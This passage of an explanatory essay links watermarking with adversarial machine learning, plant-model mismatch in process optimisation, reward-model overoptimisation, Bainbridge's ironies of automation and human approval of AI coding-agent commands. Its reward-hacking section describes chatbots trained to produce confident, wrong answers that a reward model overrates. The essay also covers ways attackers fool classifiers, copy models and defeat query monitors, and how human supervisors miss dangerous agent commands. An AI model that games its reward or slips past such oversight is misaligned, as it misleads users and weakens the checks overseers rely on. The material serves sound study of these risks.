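Here t is the change and d(t) measures its size. Apart from the names of the symbols, the problems are identical.

The simplest cases also have the same solution. A basic spam filter gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, much as the watermark detector does with pixels. A spammer who wants to change as few words as possible should start with those that have the largest weights. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) trace this attack to work on spam from 2004 and 2005. They object to judging a classifier's security by the smallest change that fools it. A real attacker who can make larger changes will do so to get well past the boundary, so Biggio and Roli prefer to measure how accuracy falls as the permitted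 change grows.

Deliberate changes do far more harm than random ones of the same size. In the keynote talk *Adversary-aware signal processing*, Barni (2012) illustrated this with two sources of random binary digits. The first produces 1s 90% of the time and the second 50%. If noise flips 20% of the digits at random, the shares of 1s become 74% and 50%, and a long enough sample still tells the sources apart. An attacker who chooses which 20% of the digits to flip can bring both shares to 70%, which makes the sources impossible to distinguish.

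Quiring and colleagues list limits to the match between the fields. A classifier's boundary has to fit its training data, while a watermark designer can choose almost any boundary that makes the mark detectable, so many watermark detectors are not learned from data. Machine learning researchers often study attackers who know everything about a model, but in watermarking, an attacker who knows the secret watermark can already defeat the scheme. Attackers can also poison a classifier's training data, which is impossible with a watermark detector that was never trained.

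### The three experiments in *Forgotten Siblings*

If the two problems are the same, methods from one field should work in the other. Quiring and colleagues tested this in both directions.

They first used deep learning to attack Broken Arrows, a watermarking scheme from a public contest in which researchers tried to break watermarks. They trained a neural network to imitate the detector, using 40,000 small grey images, half of them marked with the same secret key. They then altered 250 marked test images to fool the network, and the real detector could no longer find the watermark in any of them. The average image quality was 39.4 decibels, a difference of about 2.7 brightness levels out of 255 from the unmarked original. Random noise of similar size was much less effective.

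In *Adversarial Machine Learning Against Digital Watermarking*, Quiring and Rieck repeated the attack on larger images. Their imitation detector classified only 75% of the images correctly in one test set and 87% in the other, yet the attack again removed every watermark. An ordinary denoising filter also removed every watermark but blurred more detail, so the neural network's advantage was better image quality. Specialists who had studied Broken Arrows by hand got even better quality. The attacker also needed thousands of images marked with one key.

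The second experiment used a defence from machine learning. Biggio and colleagues had combined two classifiers, one to separate the classes and one to check whether an input looks normal. Quiring and colleagues added such a check to a simple watermark detector. It accepted plausible variations of a marked image, such as a brighter or compressed copy, and gave random answers about anything else. Oracle attacks often use badly distorted images to locate the boundary, so the random answers misled the attacker.

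Without the defence, a well-known oracle attack removed the watermark from all 50 test images. With the defence at a medium setting, the attack failed on all 50, and the detector accepted every harmless variation. A looser setting let 6% of attacks succeed, while the strictest setting rejected 4.5% of harmless images. These results cover only one attack, which did nothing to keep its images plausible. The defender also had to know the marked image in advance to define what counted as a variation of it.

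Such tests can make a detector seem more robust than it is. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2013 the security researchers Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tried to get malicious PDF files past a detector and succeeded with only 0.025% of them. They suspected that the detector's nonlinear boundary made it robust, but when they later used an attack designed for nonlinear boundaries, it worked.

The third experiment applied a watermark defence to machine learning. Some companies let customers send questions to a model without showing them the model itself. The models in the experiment were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of tests such as "is the alcohol content above 11%?" An attacker can copy a tree by searching for the exact boundaries at which its answers change, which takes many questions close to those boundaries. Watermark researchers had already built detectors for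 this pattern. Quiring and colleagues drew a margin around each boundary and blocked the customer if the average share of questions inside the margins became too high. Simulated honest customers never reached the limit.

| Data | Leaves in the tree | Questions needed to copy it without a defence | Share copied before blocking | Share copied with 40 decoy questions per real one | Same, if the attacker has half of the training data |
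|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 5 | 108 | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Car seats | 13 | 871 | 20% | 46% | 100% |
| Colleges | 19 | 2,216 | 10% | 8% | 100% |
| Orange juice | 59 | 4,804 | 20% | 48% | 100% |
| Wine quality | 89 | 9,615 | 11% | 11% | 100% |

The defence stopped the original attack early. Random decoys defeated the defence only for the tiny iris tree, where the attacker needed about 40 times as many questions as before. But decoys drawn from half of the real training data defeated it every time. The defence also assumes that the company can tell which questions come from the same attacker, which may not be possible if the attacker opens several accounts.

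### Hidden messages and dishonest sensors

Steganography, like watermarking, has a parallel with adversarial attacks. It is the practice of hiding a message in an innocent-looking image by slightly changing its pixels, and steganalysis is the detection of such messages. In 2018, Schöttle, Schlögl and colleagues argued in *Detecting Adversarial Examples* that an adversarial example resembles an image with a hidden message, because in both cases somebody has altered individual pixels and wants the result to pass as ordinary.

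They adapted one of the earliest steganalysis methods, which predicts each pixel from its eight neighbours:

prediction = ½ × (sum of the four adjacent pixels) − ¼ × (sum of the four diagonal pixels)

In a smooth area where every neighbour is 100, the prediction is 200 − 100 = 100. If the pixel is actually 103, the difference of 3 suggests someone may have changed it. The detector averages these differences over the image, giving less weight to areas where pixels are hard to predict.

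Schöttle and colleagues tried it on 10,000 handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. They attacked an ordinary network and one that other researchers had hardened by training it on adversarial examples.

| Largest change allowed per pixel | Attacks detected, ordinary network | Attacks detected, hardened network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 100% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 5% |
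| 0.4 | 100% | 85% |

The filter raised no false alarms. It missed most of the small image changes aimed at the hardened network, but that network usually classified the changed images correctly. Together, the filter and the network were right at least 96% of the time at every attack strength.

The result is impressive for a method that needs no training on attacks. But the pixels in images of handwritten digits on a plain background are unusually easy to predict from their neighbours, and the attacker knew the network but did not try to evade the filter. Schöttle and colleagues thought it would be very hard to fool the network and evade the filter at once, but they did not test this.

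Barni's keynote included another problem of this type, false data from compromised sensors. In cognitive radio, devices share measurements to find unused frequencies, and a compromised device can send false readings that look trustworthy. Suppose ten devices measure a signal whose true strength is 10, and three of them report 0. The average falls to 7, but the median remains 10. If the three report 9 instead, they are harder to detect, but they lower the average only to 9.7.

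Distributed machine learning has the same weakness. Many computers train one model together by sending in updates, and a false update from one of them can damage the model. One defence is again to replace the average with a median or something similar. Biggio and Roli describe comparable defences against poisoned training data. These look for outliers or use statistics that outliers hardly affect. Researchers on sensors and on distributed learning both call dishonest participants "Byzantine", a term from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on unreliable computers. So this resemblance probably comes more from a shared source than from independent development.

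### Who was first, and who knew?

| Date | Event | Field |
|---|---|---|
| 1997–1998 | Attacks that use a public watermark detector as an oracle | Signal processing |
| 2004–2005 | Attacks on linear spam filters | Machine learning and security |
| 2006 | A general oracle attack on watermarks that needs no knowledge of the detector's design | Signal processing |
| 2006 | Early attacks that poison training data | Machine learning and security |
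| 2013 | Attacks on nonlinear classifiers, including small neural networks, that follow the classifier's gradient | Machine learning and security |
| 2013 | Adversarial examples for deep networks | Deep learning |

Watermark researchers studied adversarial attacks about seven years before machine learning researchers did. The best evidence that nobody borrowed from the watermark work comes from Barni, a leading watermark researcher. In a 2012 talk, he said he had been surprised to learn of adversarial machine learning, a field that had existed since about 2004 and studied very similar problems. He described one attack on spam filters as famous, but "not in our community".

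Deep learning researchers also seem to have found adversarial attacks separately. According to Biggio and Roli, Christian Szegedy and his colleagues were trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer, and expected to see the object or its background change visibly. Biggio had started from spam and malware, where people expect attackers. Biggio and Roli have a personal stake in this history because they co-wrote the other 2013 paper, but they still describe the two discoveries as parallel. They add that deep learning researchers later rediscovered other methods, including attacks that use an imitation of the target model.

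Because the two fields worked separately, machine learning researchers were slow to learn from work on watermarking. Both fields tried to confuse attackers by adding randomness to the detector or classifier. By 2009 watermark researchers had shown that an attacker could often get around this by working with an averaged decision boundary. In 2018 Quiring and colleagues were still recommending that lesson to machine learning researchers.

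*Forgotten Siblings* exaggerates a little in saying that the two communities had worked in parallel "so far". *Coping with the enemy* (Barni and Pérez González, 2013), which it cites, had already proposed a common framework for watermarking, image forensics and adversarial machine learning. The proposal does not seem to have changed much at first, since *Adversarial Signal Processing* (Pérez González, 2016) still described communities that had solved similar problems independently, with little or no interaction.

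### Contact after 2018

Some researchers took up the connection. Schöttle and colleagues named *Forgotten Siblings* as the work closest to their own, and Barni cited Biggio and Roli's history in teaching slides on biometrics. But several of the clearest later links come from Quiring himself, including the follow-up attack on Broken Arrows and his dissertation, Quiring (2021). These links are better evidence that he kept pursuing the connection than that either field changed its habits.

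Both fields have since begun to study the watermarks that developers want to put in images made by generative AI. Semantic watermarks are added as the image is generated, which was supposed to make them especially hard to remove. AlphaGalileo's *Semantic watermarks for AI image recognition can be easily manipulated* reports that in 2025 a team from Ruhr University Bochum, again including Quiring, showed how attackers could remove or forge these marks using a single marked image. The attacks worked on image generators of different designs, and the team knew of no effective defence. Forgery may be more troubling than removal, because it lets someone make a genuine photograph look AI-generated.

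The team presented this work at a major computer vision conference, where most of the audience works on neural networks. The goals of removing and forging marks come from the older watermarking literature, but the attacks exploit a generative model's internal representations. Anyone defending these watermarks now needs to know both watermarking and neural networks.

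## What happens when an optimiser trusts a wrong model?

Unlike an attacker who searches for a classifier's errors, an optimiser can find a model's errors without anyone intending it. An optimiser that compares many settings tends to pick ones whose profit the model overestimates, because the overestimate makes them look attractive. Suppose 100 settings are equally profitable and the model's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of $1,000 a day. On average, the setting that looks best will seem about $2,500 a day better than it is. Process engineers have worked on this problem since the 1970s, when computers began to choose the settings of refineries and chemical plants.

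### Real-time optimisation

In real-time optimisation, a computer fits a model to recent measurements, calculates the most profitable temperatures and flows, applies them to the plant, waits for the plant to settle, and repeats. Marchetti, François and colleagues (2016), in *Modifier Adaptation for Real-Time Optimization*, call applying the settings "quite hazardous" without further safeguards, because the settings are optimal only for the model. The most profitable point often lies at a pressure or temperature limit, so a small error in the model's prediction of that pressure or temperature can push the plant past the limit.

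Refitting the model helps if only its parameter values are wrong. But the model may also have the wrong structure, for instance because it leaves out a side reaction. Engineers call both kinds of error plant-model mismatch.

Suppose a plant's true cost at setting u is (u − 3)², so the best setting is 3. The engineers' model of the cost is (u − 2)² + θ, where θ is a constant that they refit after every round. With θ initially 0, the optimiser chooses u = 2, where the model predicts a cost of 0. The plant's measured cost is 1, so the engineers set θ to 1. The model now matches the measurement, but its best setting is still 2. The optimiser will therefore choose 2 in every later round, and comparing the predicted cost with the measured cost will not reveal the error.

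Refitting can work only if some parameter values put the model's optimum in the same place as the plant's. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) calls this condition model adequacy. For the model here, no value of θ meets it. Marchetti and colleagues report that the condition is hard to achieve in practice and hard to check.

### Modifier adaptation

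To improve on its current setting, an optimiser mainly needs the slope of the true cost, which is how fast the cost rises or falls as the setting changes. Modifier adaptation keeps the wrong model and corrects its slope. At the current setting, the engineers calculate a modifier

λ = slope of the plant's cost − slope of the model's cost

and the optimiser then minimises the model's cost plus λu.

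In the example, the plant's slope at u = 2 is 2(2 − 3) = −2 and the model's is 0, so λ = −2. The optimiser now minimises (u − 2)² − 2u, which is lowest at u = 3, the true optimum. At u = 3 the plant's slope is 0 and the model's is 2, so λ is again −2 and the optimiser stays there. *Optimization Algorithms as Robust Feedback Controllers* (2021) points out that the method corrects the optimisation problem without learning a better model of the plant.

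One step was enough because the two cost curves have the same shape. If the model's curve is too steep or too flat, the optimiser moves too little or too far:

| Model's cost | Settings the optimiser tries |
|---|---|
| 2(u − 2)² | 2, 2.5, 2.75, 2.875, and so on towards 3 |
| (u − 2)² | 2, 3, 3 |
| ½(u − 2)² | 2, 4, 2, 4, and so on without settling |

A common remedy for overshooting is to move only part of the way. With the flattest model, going halfway from 2 to 4 happens to land on 3. Another remedy is a trust region, which limits the size of each step according to how well the last prediction turned out. The corrected model predicts that the step from 2 to 4 will cut the cost by 2, but the plant's cost is 1 at both settings, so the optimiser goes back to 2 and tries a shorter step. If the limit is 1, it moves to 3, where the model predicts a fall of 1.5 and the plant's cost falls by 1.

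The method handles constraints in the same way. If the model predicts a pressure of 9 bar and the gauge reads 9.5, the optimiser adds 0.5 to its pressure predictions and also corrects their slope. If the procedure settles, the final point meets the conditions for an optimum on the real plant, within the plant's limits. But it may not settle, and the plant may exceed its limits on the way.

The slopes are also hard to measure. To measure one, an operator changes a setting slightly, waits for the plant to settle and compares the costs. Between u = 2 and u = 2.1 the true cost falls from 1 to 0.81, which gives a slope of −1.9. If each reading can be off by up to 0.05, the measured slope could be anything from −2.9 to −0.9. A larger change would reduce the effect of the noise, but it would disturb the plant more and average the slope over a wider range. This is Feldbaum's dilemma between acting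 well and probing. Each additional setting also needs its own experiment. Marchetti and colleagues describe a version that needs fewer experiments because it measures slopes only in the few directions that matter most. Engineers have used it to control a power-generating kite.

The idea took about thirty years to reach this form. *On the equivalence between the modifier-adaptation and trust-region frameworks* (2013) traces it to work by Roberts in 1978. His method corrected the slope but also refitted the model, which later researchers showed was unnecessary. In *Modifier-Adaptation Methodology for Real-Time Optimization* (2009), Marchetti, Chachuat and Bonvin defined the modifiers for both cost and constraints and tested the method on a real system of three tanks. According to *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015), the underlying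 conflict is that the parameters that best fit the plant's outputs may not best locate its optimum.

### Doyle's missing margins

An almost exact model can also mislead an optimiser. By the 1970s, control engineers could calculate the best controller for a linear model with a quadratic cost, the sum of squared deviations and squared control effort. If this controller can measure every part of the plant's state, it tolerates large errors in the model. The system stays stable even if the controller's commands have only half the effect that the model predicts, or many times that effect.

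Usually some of the state is hidden, so engineers add a Kalman filter, which makes the best estimate of the state from noisy measurements. The resulting controller is still optimal for the model. John Doyle, then at Honeywell in Minneapolis, asked how much error this controller is guaranteed to tolerate.

 

The complete abstract of Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, reads "There are none." He proved it with a plant that has only two state variables. Let m be the real effect of the controller's commands divided by the effect in the model, so that m = 1 if the model is right. The loop can be stable only if

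m < 1 + 1/(d·f), with f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ)

Here q is the designer's penalty on deviations relative to control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbances in the model.

| q and σ | Error in m that makes the loop unstable |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% |
| 100 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% |

The more tightly the designer makes the controller hold the plant, the smaller the modelling error that can destabilise the system. Doyle remarked that engineers had often tightened control in this way to try to make their designs less sensitive.

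The notes *doyle counterexample* compare several controllers for this plant. With q and σ both set to 1, the optimal design tolerates values of m between 0.92 and 1.06. A PID controller, the simple type that most factories use, tolerates any value above 0.33.

The optimal controller allowed for random disturbances, but its design assumed that the strength of its commands was known exactly. A safety margin against an error in that strength would have worsened the calculated performance with no calculated benefit. Optimality therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to errors that the optimisation leaves out. A single counterexample can't show how common such fragile designs are, and Doyle advised testing the margins of each design. He also suggested adding fictitious noise to the model when designing the filter, which makes the filter slightly worse according to the original model but makes the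 controller more tolerant of errors.

### Chance constraints and safety margins

Reinforcement learning gives process engineers a more powerful optimiser, which makes the problem more serious. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes that many standard methods satisfy a constraint only on average. A reactor whose average temperature equals its limit may be above that limit half the time. A chance constraint instead requires the limit to hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

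If the model's prediction error is normally distributed with standard deviation s, a 95% chance constraint requires the controller to keep the predicted temperature at least 1.645s below the limit. With a limit of 92°C and s = 1°C, the controller can aim no higher than about 90.4°C. Far from the training data, s grows and the margin grows with it, so the controller no longer gains by operating where the model's predictions are unreliable.

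Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, applied this idea to reinforcement learning. They trained a controller for a simulated bioreactor that makes a blue pigment, ran it many times to see how widely the results varied, and tightened the constraints by margins, called backoffs, to allow for that variation. They then retrained it and searched for the smallest backoffs that would keep the controller within all constraints in at least 99% of runs. Almost half of 1,000 test runs broke a constraint without backoffs, and none did with them. The final amount of product fell by only about 2%, from 0.167 to 0.163.

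Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026), in *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, showed more directly how an optimiser exploits a learned model. Their controller uses the model to plan ahead at every step, so it is related to reinforcement learning but not an example of it. It ran a simulated polymer reactor that gives off a lot of heat. The temperature had to stay between 88 and 92°C, and a second limit kept the reactor safe if all cooling failed. The model started with data from one two-hour batch run by a simple controller and learned from each new batch. Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment 20 times with different measurement noise.

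When the goal was to maximise polymer output, the controller without chance constraints severely violated both the quality and the safety limits in its first batch. It chose actions far from the data, where the model wrongly predicted that the limits would hold. Large violations continued in the next few batches, although the model's data now included examples of these failures. With 95% chance constraints, none of the 20 first batches broke a limit. The controller began close to the familiar data and made less polymer, then expanded its range as it learned. Both versions approached the output of a controller with a perfect model by about the seventh batch.

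When the goal was only to hold the temperature at 90°C, neither version broke any limits. That goal kept the reactor in the middle of the permitted range and also penalised uncertain predictions. So whether the learned model was dangerous depended on the objective it was used with.

Chance constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. If the limits are 4°C apart and each must be met with 95% confidence, no temperature satisfies both once s exceeds about 1.2°C. Tan and colleagues therefore replaced some constraints with heavy penalties, which gave up the strict guarantee.

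Another approach is to give the learner fewer options. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) trained 288 agents to directly control a simulated reactor of the same type, with penalties for breaking constraints. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the safest of these still violated constraints in 1.54% of the states it passed through. Other agents could only adjust 14 numbers in an operating recipe of the kind experts write, such as how fast to increase the feed. The best of these agents broke no constraints in the tests and finished batches more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned recipe.

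A safety margin can be too large. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated an antibody process in *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* and measured an average economic loss of 1.43 with no protection. A safety filter without a margin reduced the loss to 1.06, but a margin large enough to prevent every violation raised it to 1.28. Their method learns the margin that minimises economic loss while the plant runs. Accepting some violations to reduce losses makes sense when the result is a rejected product, but hardly when it is an explosion.

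All these results come from simulations, and few such controllers run real plants. Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, attribute this limited use to the lack of a principled test for whether a trained controller is safe to use. Their test approves a controller, rejects it or falls back on a conventional one. In simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant, 4.4% of the controllers it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. The test's statistical guarantee applies only if the plant's real conditions match those the engineers specified.

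### Reward hacking and over-optimised reward models

Chatbot developers often train a neural network, called a reward model, on people's comparisons of answers so that it can predict which answers they would prefer. They then train the chatbot to score well on it. The reward model takes the place of the plant model, and training leads the chatbot to give answers that the reward model overrates, such as long and confident answers that are wrong, which is a form of reward hacking through a learned objective.

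Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They let a large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its verdicts, and optimised answers against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell. When they simply picked the best of many answers, the large model's score followed a curve of the form

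R = d(a − bd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the original chatbot's, and a and b are constants. With a = 1 and b = 0.1, for example, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d = 5 and is back to zero at d = 10.

Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot, which resembles a trust region. But process engineers expand or shrink their trust region after comparing the predicted improvement with the real one. A chatbot's developers can make that comparison only as well as they can measure real improvement.

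The two problems differ mainly in whether the true objective can be measured. Marchetti and colleagues' formulation assumes that engineers can calculate the true cost from the plant's measurements, and every modifier depends on this. In alignment, it may be impossible to measure the true objective. Gao and colleagues could watch the true score fall only because they had built an artificial scorer to serve as the true objective.

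Suppose the true cost is again (u − 3)², but the people who judge the results perceive it as (u − 2.5)². At u = 2 the slope they report is −1, so the modifier is −1 and the optimiser moves to 2.5 and stays there. The correction has found the exact minimum of the perceived cost, but the true cost is lowest at u = 3. More feedback of the same kind would not reveal the remaining error.

Plants also have this problem to some extent. A refinery's accounts may leave out pollution or slow damage to equipment, and Wiener's bottle factory could count its bottles exactly while it went bankrupt. But an engineer can usually add a missing cost once somebody notices it, whereas it is much harder to account for a harm such as people being misled by an answer they liked.

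### From inverse optimal control to inverse reinforcement learning

If people can't write down an objective, a machine might infer it from what they do. The control theorist Rudolf Kalman posed a version of this problem in 1964, when he asked which controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost, and what that cost is.

For a plant x′ = u with controller u = −kx and a cost equal to the integral of qx² + u², the best gain is k = √q. An observer who sees an operator use a gain of 3 can therefore infer that q = 9, and so that the operator weights squared deviation nine times as heavily as squared effort. Doubling both terms of the cost would lead to the same behaviour, so the observer can recover only the ratio of the weights.

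Some sensible behaviour is not optimal for any such cost. For the unstable plant x′ = x + u, the optimal gain is 1 + √(1 + q), which is at least 2 for any q ≥ 0. A gain of 1.5 also stabilises the plant, but no value of q ≥ 0 makes it optimal. Kalman's general condition for optimality also implies that optimal controllers have generous stability margins when they measure the full state. Doyle showed that these margins can vanish when a filter has to estimate the state.

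Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in 2000. They wanted to recover the reward behind observed behaviour, partly to understand animals. A foraging bee, for example, might weigh nectar against flying time and the risk from predators. They faced a stronger form of Kalman's ambiguity, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Their algorithms therefore selected rewards that made the observed actions clearly better than the alternatives.

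In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed a cooperative version of this, in the form of a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. A robot that watches someone make coffee should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself. The person may also do better by choosing actions that teach the robot than by behaving as if it were not there. Because the robot remains uncertain about the objective, it has a reason to keep learning instead of optimising its first guess.

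The 2016 method openly borrowed from the 2000 one, or simply continued it, since it kept the earlier name and Russell worked on both. It is less clear whether Ng and Russell borrowed from Kalman. The dates allow it, but their motives and mathematics differed from his, so the resemblance alone doesn't establish it. The two lines do share a source, since optimal control and reinforcement learning both draw on the dynamic programming that Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s. By 2016 machine learning researchers were also using the control theory term "inverse optimal control", as in the title *Guided Cost Learning: Deep Inverse Optimal Control via Policy Optimization*.

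Process engineers have since brought inverse reinforcement learning back into engineering from AI. The 2025 survey of reinforcement learning in their field cites Ng and Russell, as well as a 2022 study that used the inverse method to find control policies for a crystallisation process.

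## Can people supervise automation that is usually right?

Refineries and chemical plants can run for weeks under automatic control, but people still staff the control room to notice when something goes wrong and take over. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought nobody could do this job well. She made the case to control engineers in *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper that drew mainly on process plants.

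### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. These leftover tasks may be an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. Usually the operator has to watch the automatic system and take control when it fails.

Taking over from automation requires skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it oscillate. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency there is no time for this, and the plant is probably behaving strangely, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

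Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log does not ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

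A good controller can also hide a fault. Suppose a reactor's cooling pipes slowly clog. The controller keeps the temperature constant by opening the cooling valve from 50% to 60% and eventually to 100%. The temperature starts to rise only once the valve is fully open, when the controller can no longer correct it. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual control movements like these, and to fail obviously instead of gradually.

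Bainbridge's most far-reaching point is that supervising the computer is "an impossible task" for the operator. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. The operator therefore can't check its decisions in real time, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to run the plant, it is unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

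Lisanne Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. If people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a speed and by methods that people can follow, even if this is less efficient. If a failure can develop within seconds, the protection must be automatic. If engineers can't make that protection reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, they should not build the process. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

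Bainbridge gave no error rates, but Skitka and colleagues measured some in a 1999 flight simulation experiment, which *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* (2026) recounts. People with an automated aid missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to report, while people without an aid missed 3%.

### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Alarms are meant to make up for poor vigilance, but they can also overwhelm an operator. On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every 2.4 seconds.

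*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a case summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists several causes. A control valve was shut although the control system indicated that it was open. The screens gave no overview of the process, the number of alarms made the operators less effective, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. Better alarms alone might not have prevented the accident, because the operators also had false information about the valve.

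Engineers then set limits on how many alarms one person should receive. According to Emerson, which makes control systems, the first widely circulated targets for the chemical industry appeared in 1999, in a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. An American standard followed in 2009 and an international one in 2014. Slides from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE, 2021) compare the targets. An operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. Alarms at Milford Haven came about 25 times faster than the limit for an upset.

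Meeting the targets mostly means removing alarms. HSE advises plants to raise alarms only for things that deserve an operator's attention. If a tank's "very high" alarm goes off, for example, the system can suppress the "high" alarm, which is now redundant.

### Layers of protection

Process engineers also stopped relying on any single safeguard. In a typical plant, the basic control system keeps the process within its normal range. If it fails, an alarm alerts the operator to act. If the operator fails too, a separate shutdown system closes valves or cuts the power. The shutdown system has its own sensors, logic and valves, and its only function is to bring the plant to a safe state. It resembles the fallback in Sha's Simplex architecture, but it usually stops the process instead of continuing to run it.

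The main international standard for these systems is IEC 61511, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission. Under its first edition (IEC, 2003), engineers could not assume that an ordinary control system reduced risk by a factor of ten or more unless they built it to the standard's requirements. The shutdown system had to be independent enough that a failure of the control system could not compromise it. The standard permitted the two to share a sensor or valve if an analysis showed that the overall risk was acceptable, but many engineers share no parts between them.

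The benefit of layers comes from multiplication. Suppose that something goes wrong with the controller once in ten years, that the operator fails to respond correctly one time in ten, and that the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred. The accident rate is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

or one accident in 10,000 years. The operator's figure is the one HSE considers typical for a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a plant may be able to claim one failure in a hundred, but no better.

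The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently. Suppose that a shared cause, such as a power cut or a bad maintenance procedure, disables both the operator's alarm and the shutdown system 1% of the time. The rate becomes

0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011 a year

which is eleven times as high. Adding more layers with the same weakness barely helps:

| Protection | One accident in |
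|---|---|
| Two independent layers | 10,000 years |
| Two layers, shared cause 1% of the time | About 910 years |
| Same, plus a third layer that fails 1 time in 100 and has the same weakness | About 1,000 years |
| Two layers, shared cause 0.1% of the time | About 5,000 years |

Without the shared cause, the third layer would have brought the figure to a million years. An engineer with the second arrangement should therefore look for the shared cause before buying more equipment. Software has a similar problem, because programs written by separate teams can contain the same mistakes.

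Independence is especially hard to establish when people are involved. The Health and Safety Executive's laboratory (HSL, 2016) pointed out that an operator often both controls the process and responds when control fails. An operator who has misunderstood the state of the plant may cause the problem and then misread the alarm for the same reason. Shared equipment can create the same dependence. If a faulty level sensor gives the controller a wrong reading, an alarm that uses the same sensor will stay silent, and the operator no longer counts as a layer of protection.

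### People who supervise AI agents

Coding agents, AI systems that write software and run commands, put many people in the position of Bainbridge's operator. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, traditionally asked its user for permission before running a command. According to *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp*, users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not show that users were careless. But it does mean that a permission request, unlike a well-chosen alarm, was almost no help in recognizing a dangerous command.

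*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, reports a direct test of human supervision. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

If a supervisor who misses 86.4% of dangers replaces the operator in the plant calculation, the expected interval between accidents falls from 10,000 years to about 1,160. The classifier misses 11%, close to HSE's figure for a typical operator.

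The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. They may also have been less careful because mistakes in the test environment could not damage anything of their own. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. Still, the difference is large enough that it is hard to dismiss.

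The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands, so multiplying their failure rates as if they were independent would make the combination look safer than it was. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Together with the earlier figures, this implies that the classifier and a tester both blocked 137 commands, and that testers caught only 6 of the 116 that the classifier missed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have caught about 16.

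*Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* reports that the testers caught about 17% of planted commands early in a session and 5% after more than 50 requests. Each tester saw only one planted command, so part of the drop may come from differences between people who had short sessions and people who had long ones. The article also reports that users rejected 39% of the agent's overall plans, and concludes that people are better at judging plans than single commands. This is plausible, but the 39% figure doesn't measure how well people catch dangerous plans. Users may reject a plan because they have changed their minds, and nobody tested them with planted dangerous plans.

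*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 reviewers in real projects through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. From the least experienced tenth of the reviews to the most experienced, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and detailed comments fell by 22%. The size of the submissions stayed about the same, and the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell over the same period. Growing carelessness would explain this pattern, but so would justified trust, if reviewers had learned which agents and tasks gave good results. Deciding between these explanations would require counting the faults that reviewers let through.

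A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), looked for signs of habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments. Standard measures of language did not detect it, but a small neural network using numerical representations of whole sentences did so moderately well. Such a tool would be an alarm for the supervisor, so Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm fails would apply to it too.

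### Scalable oversight and off switches

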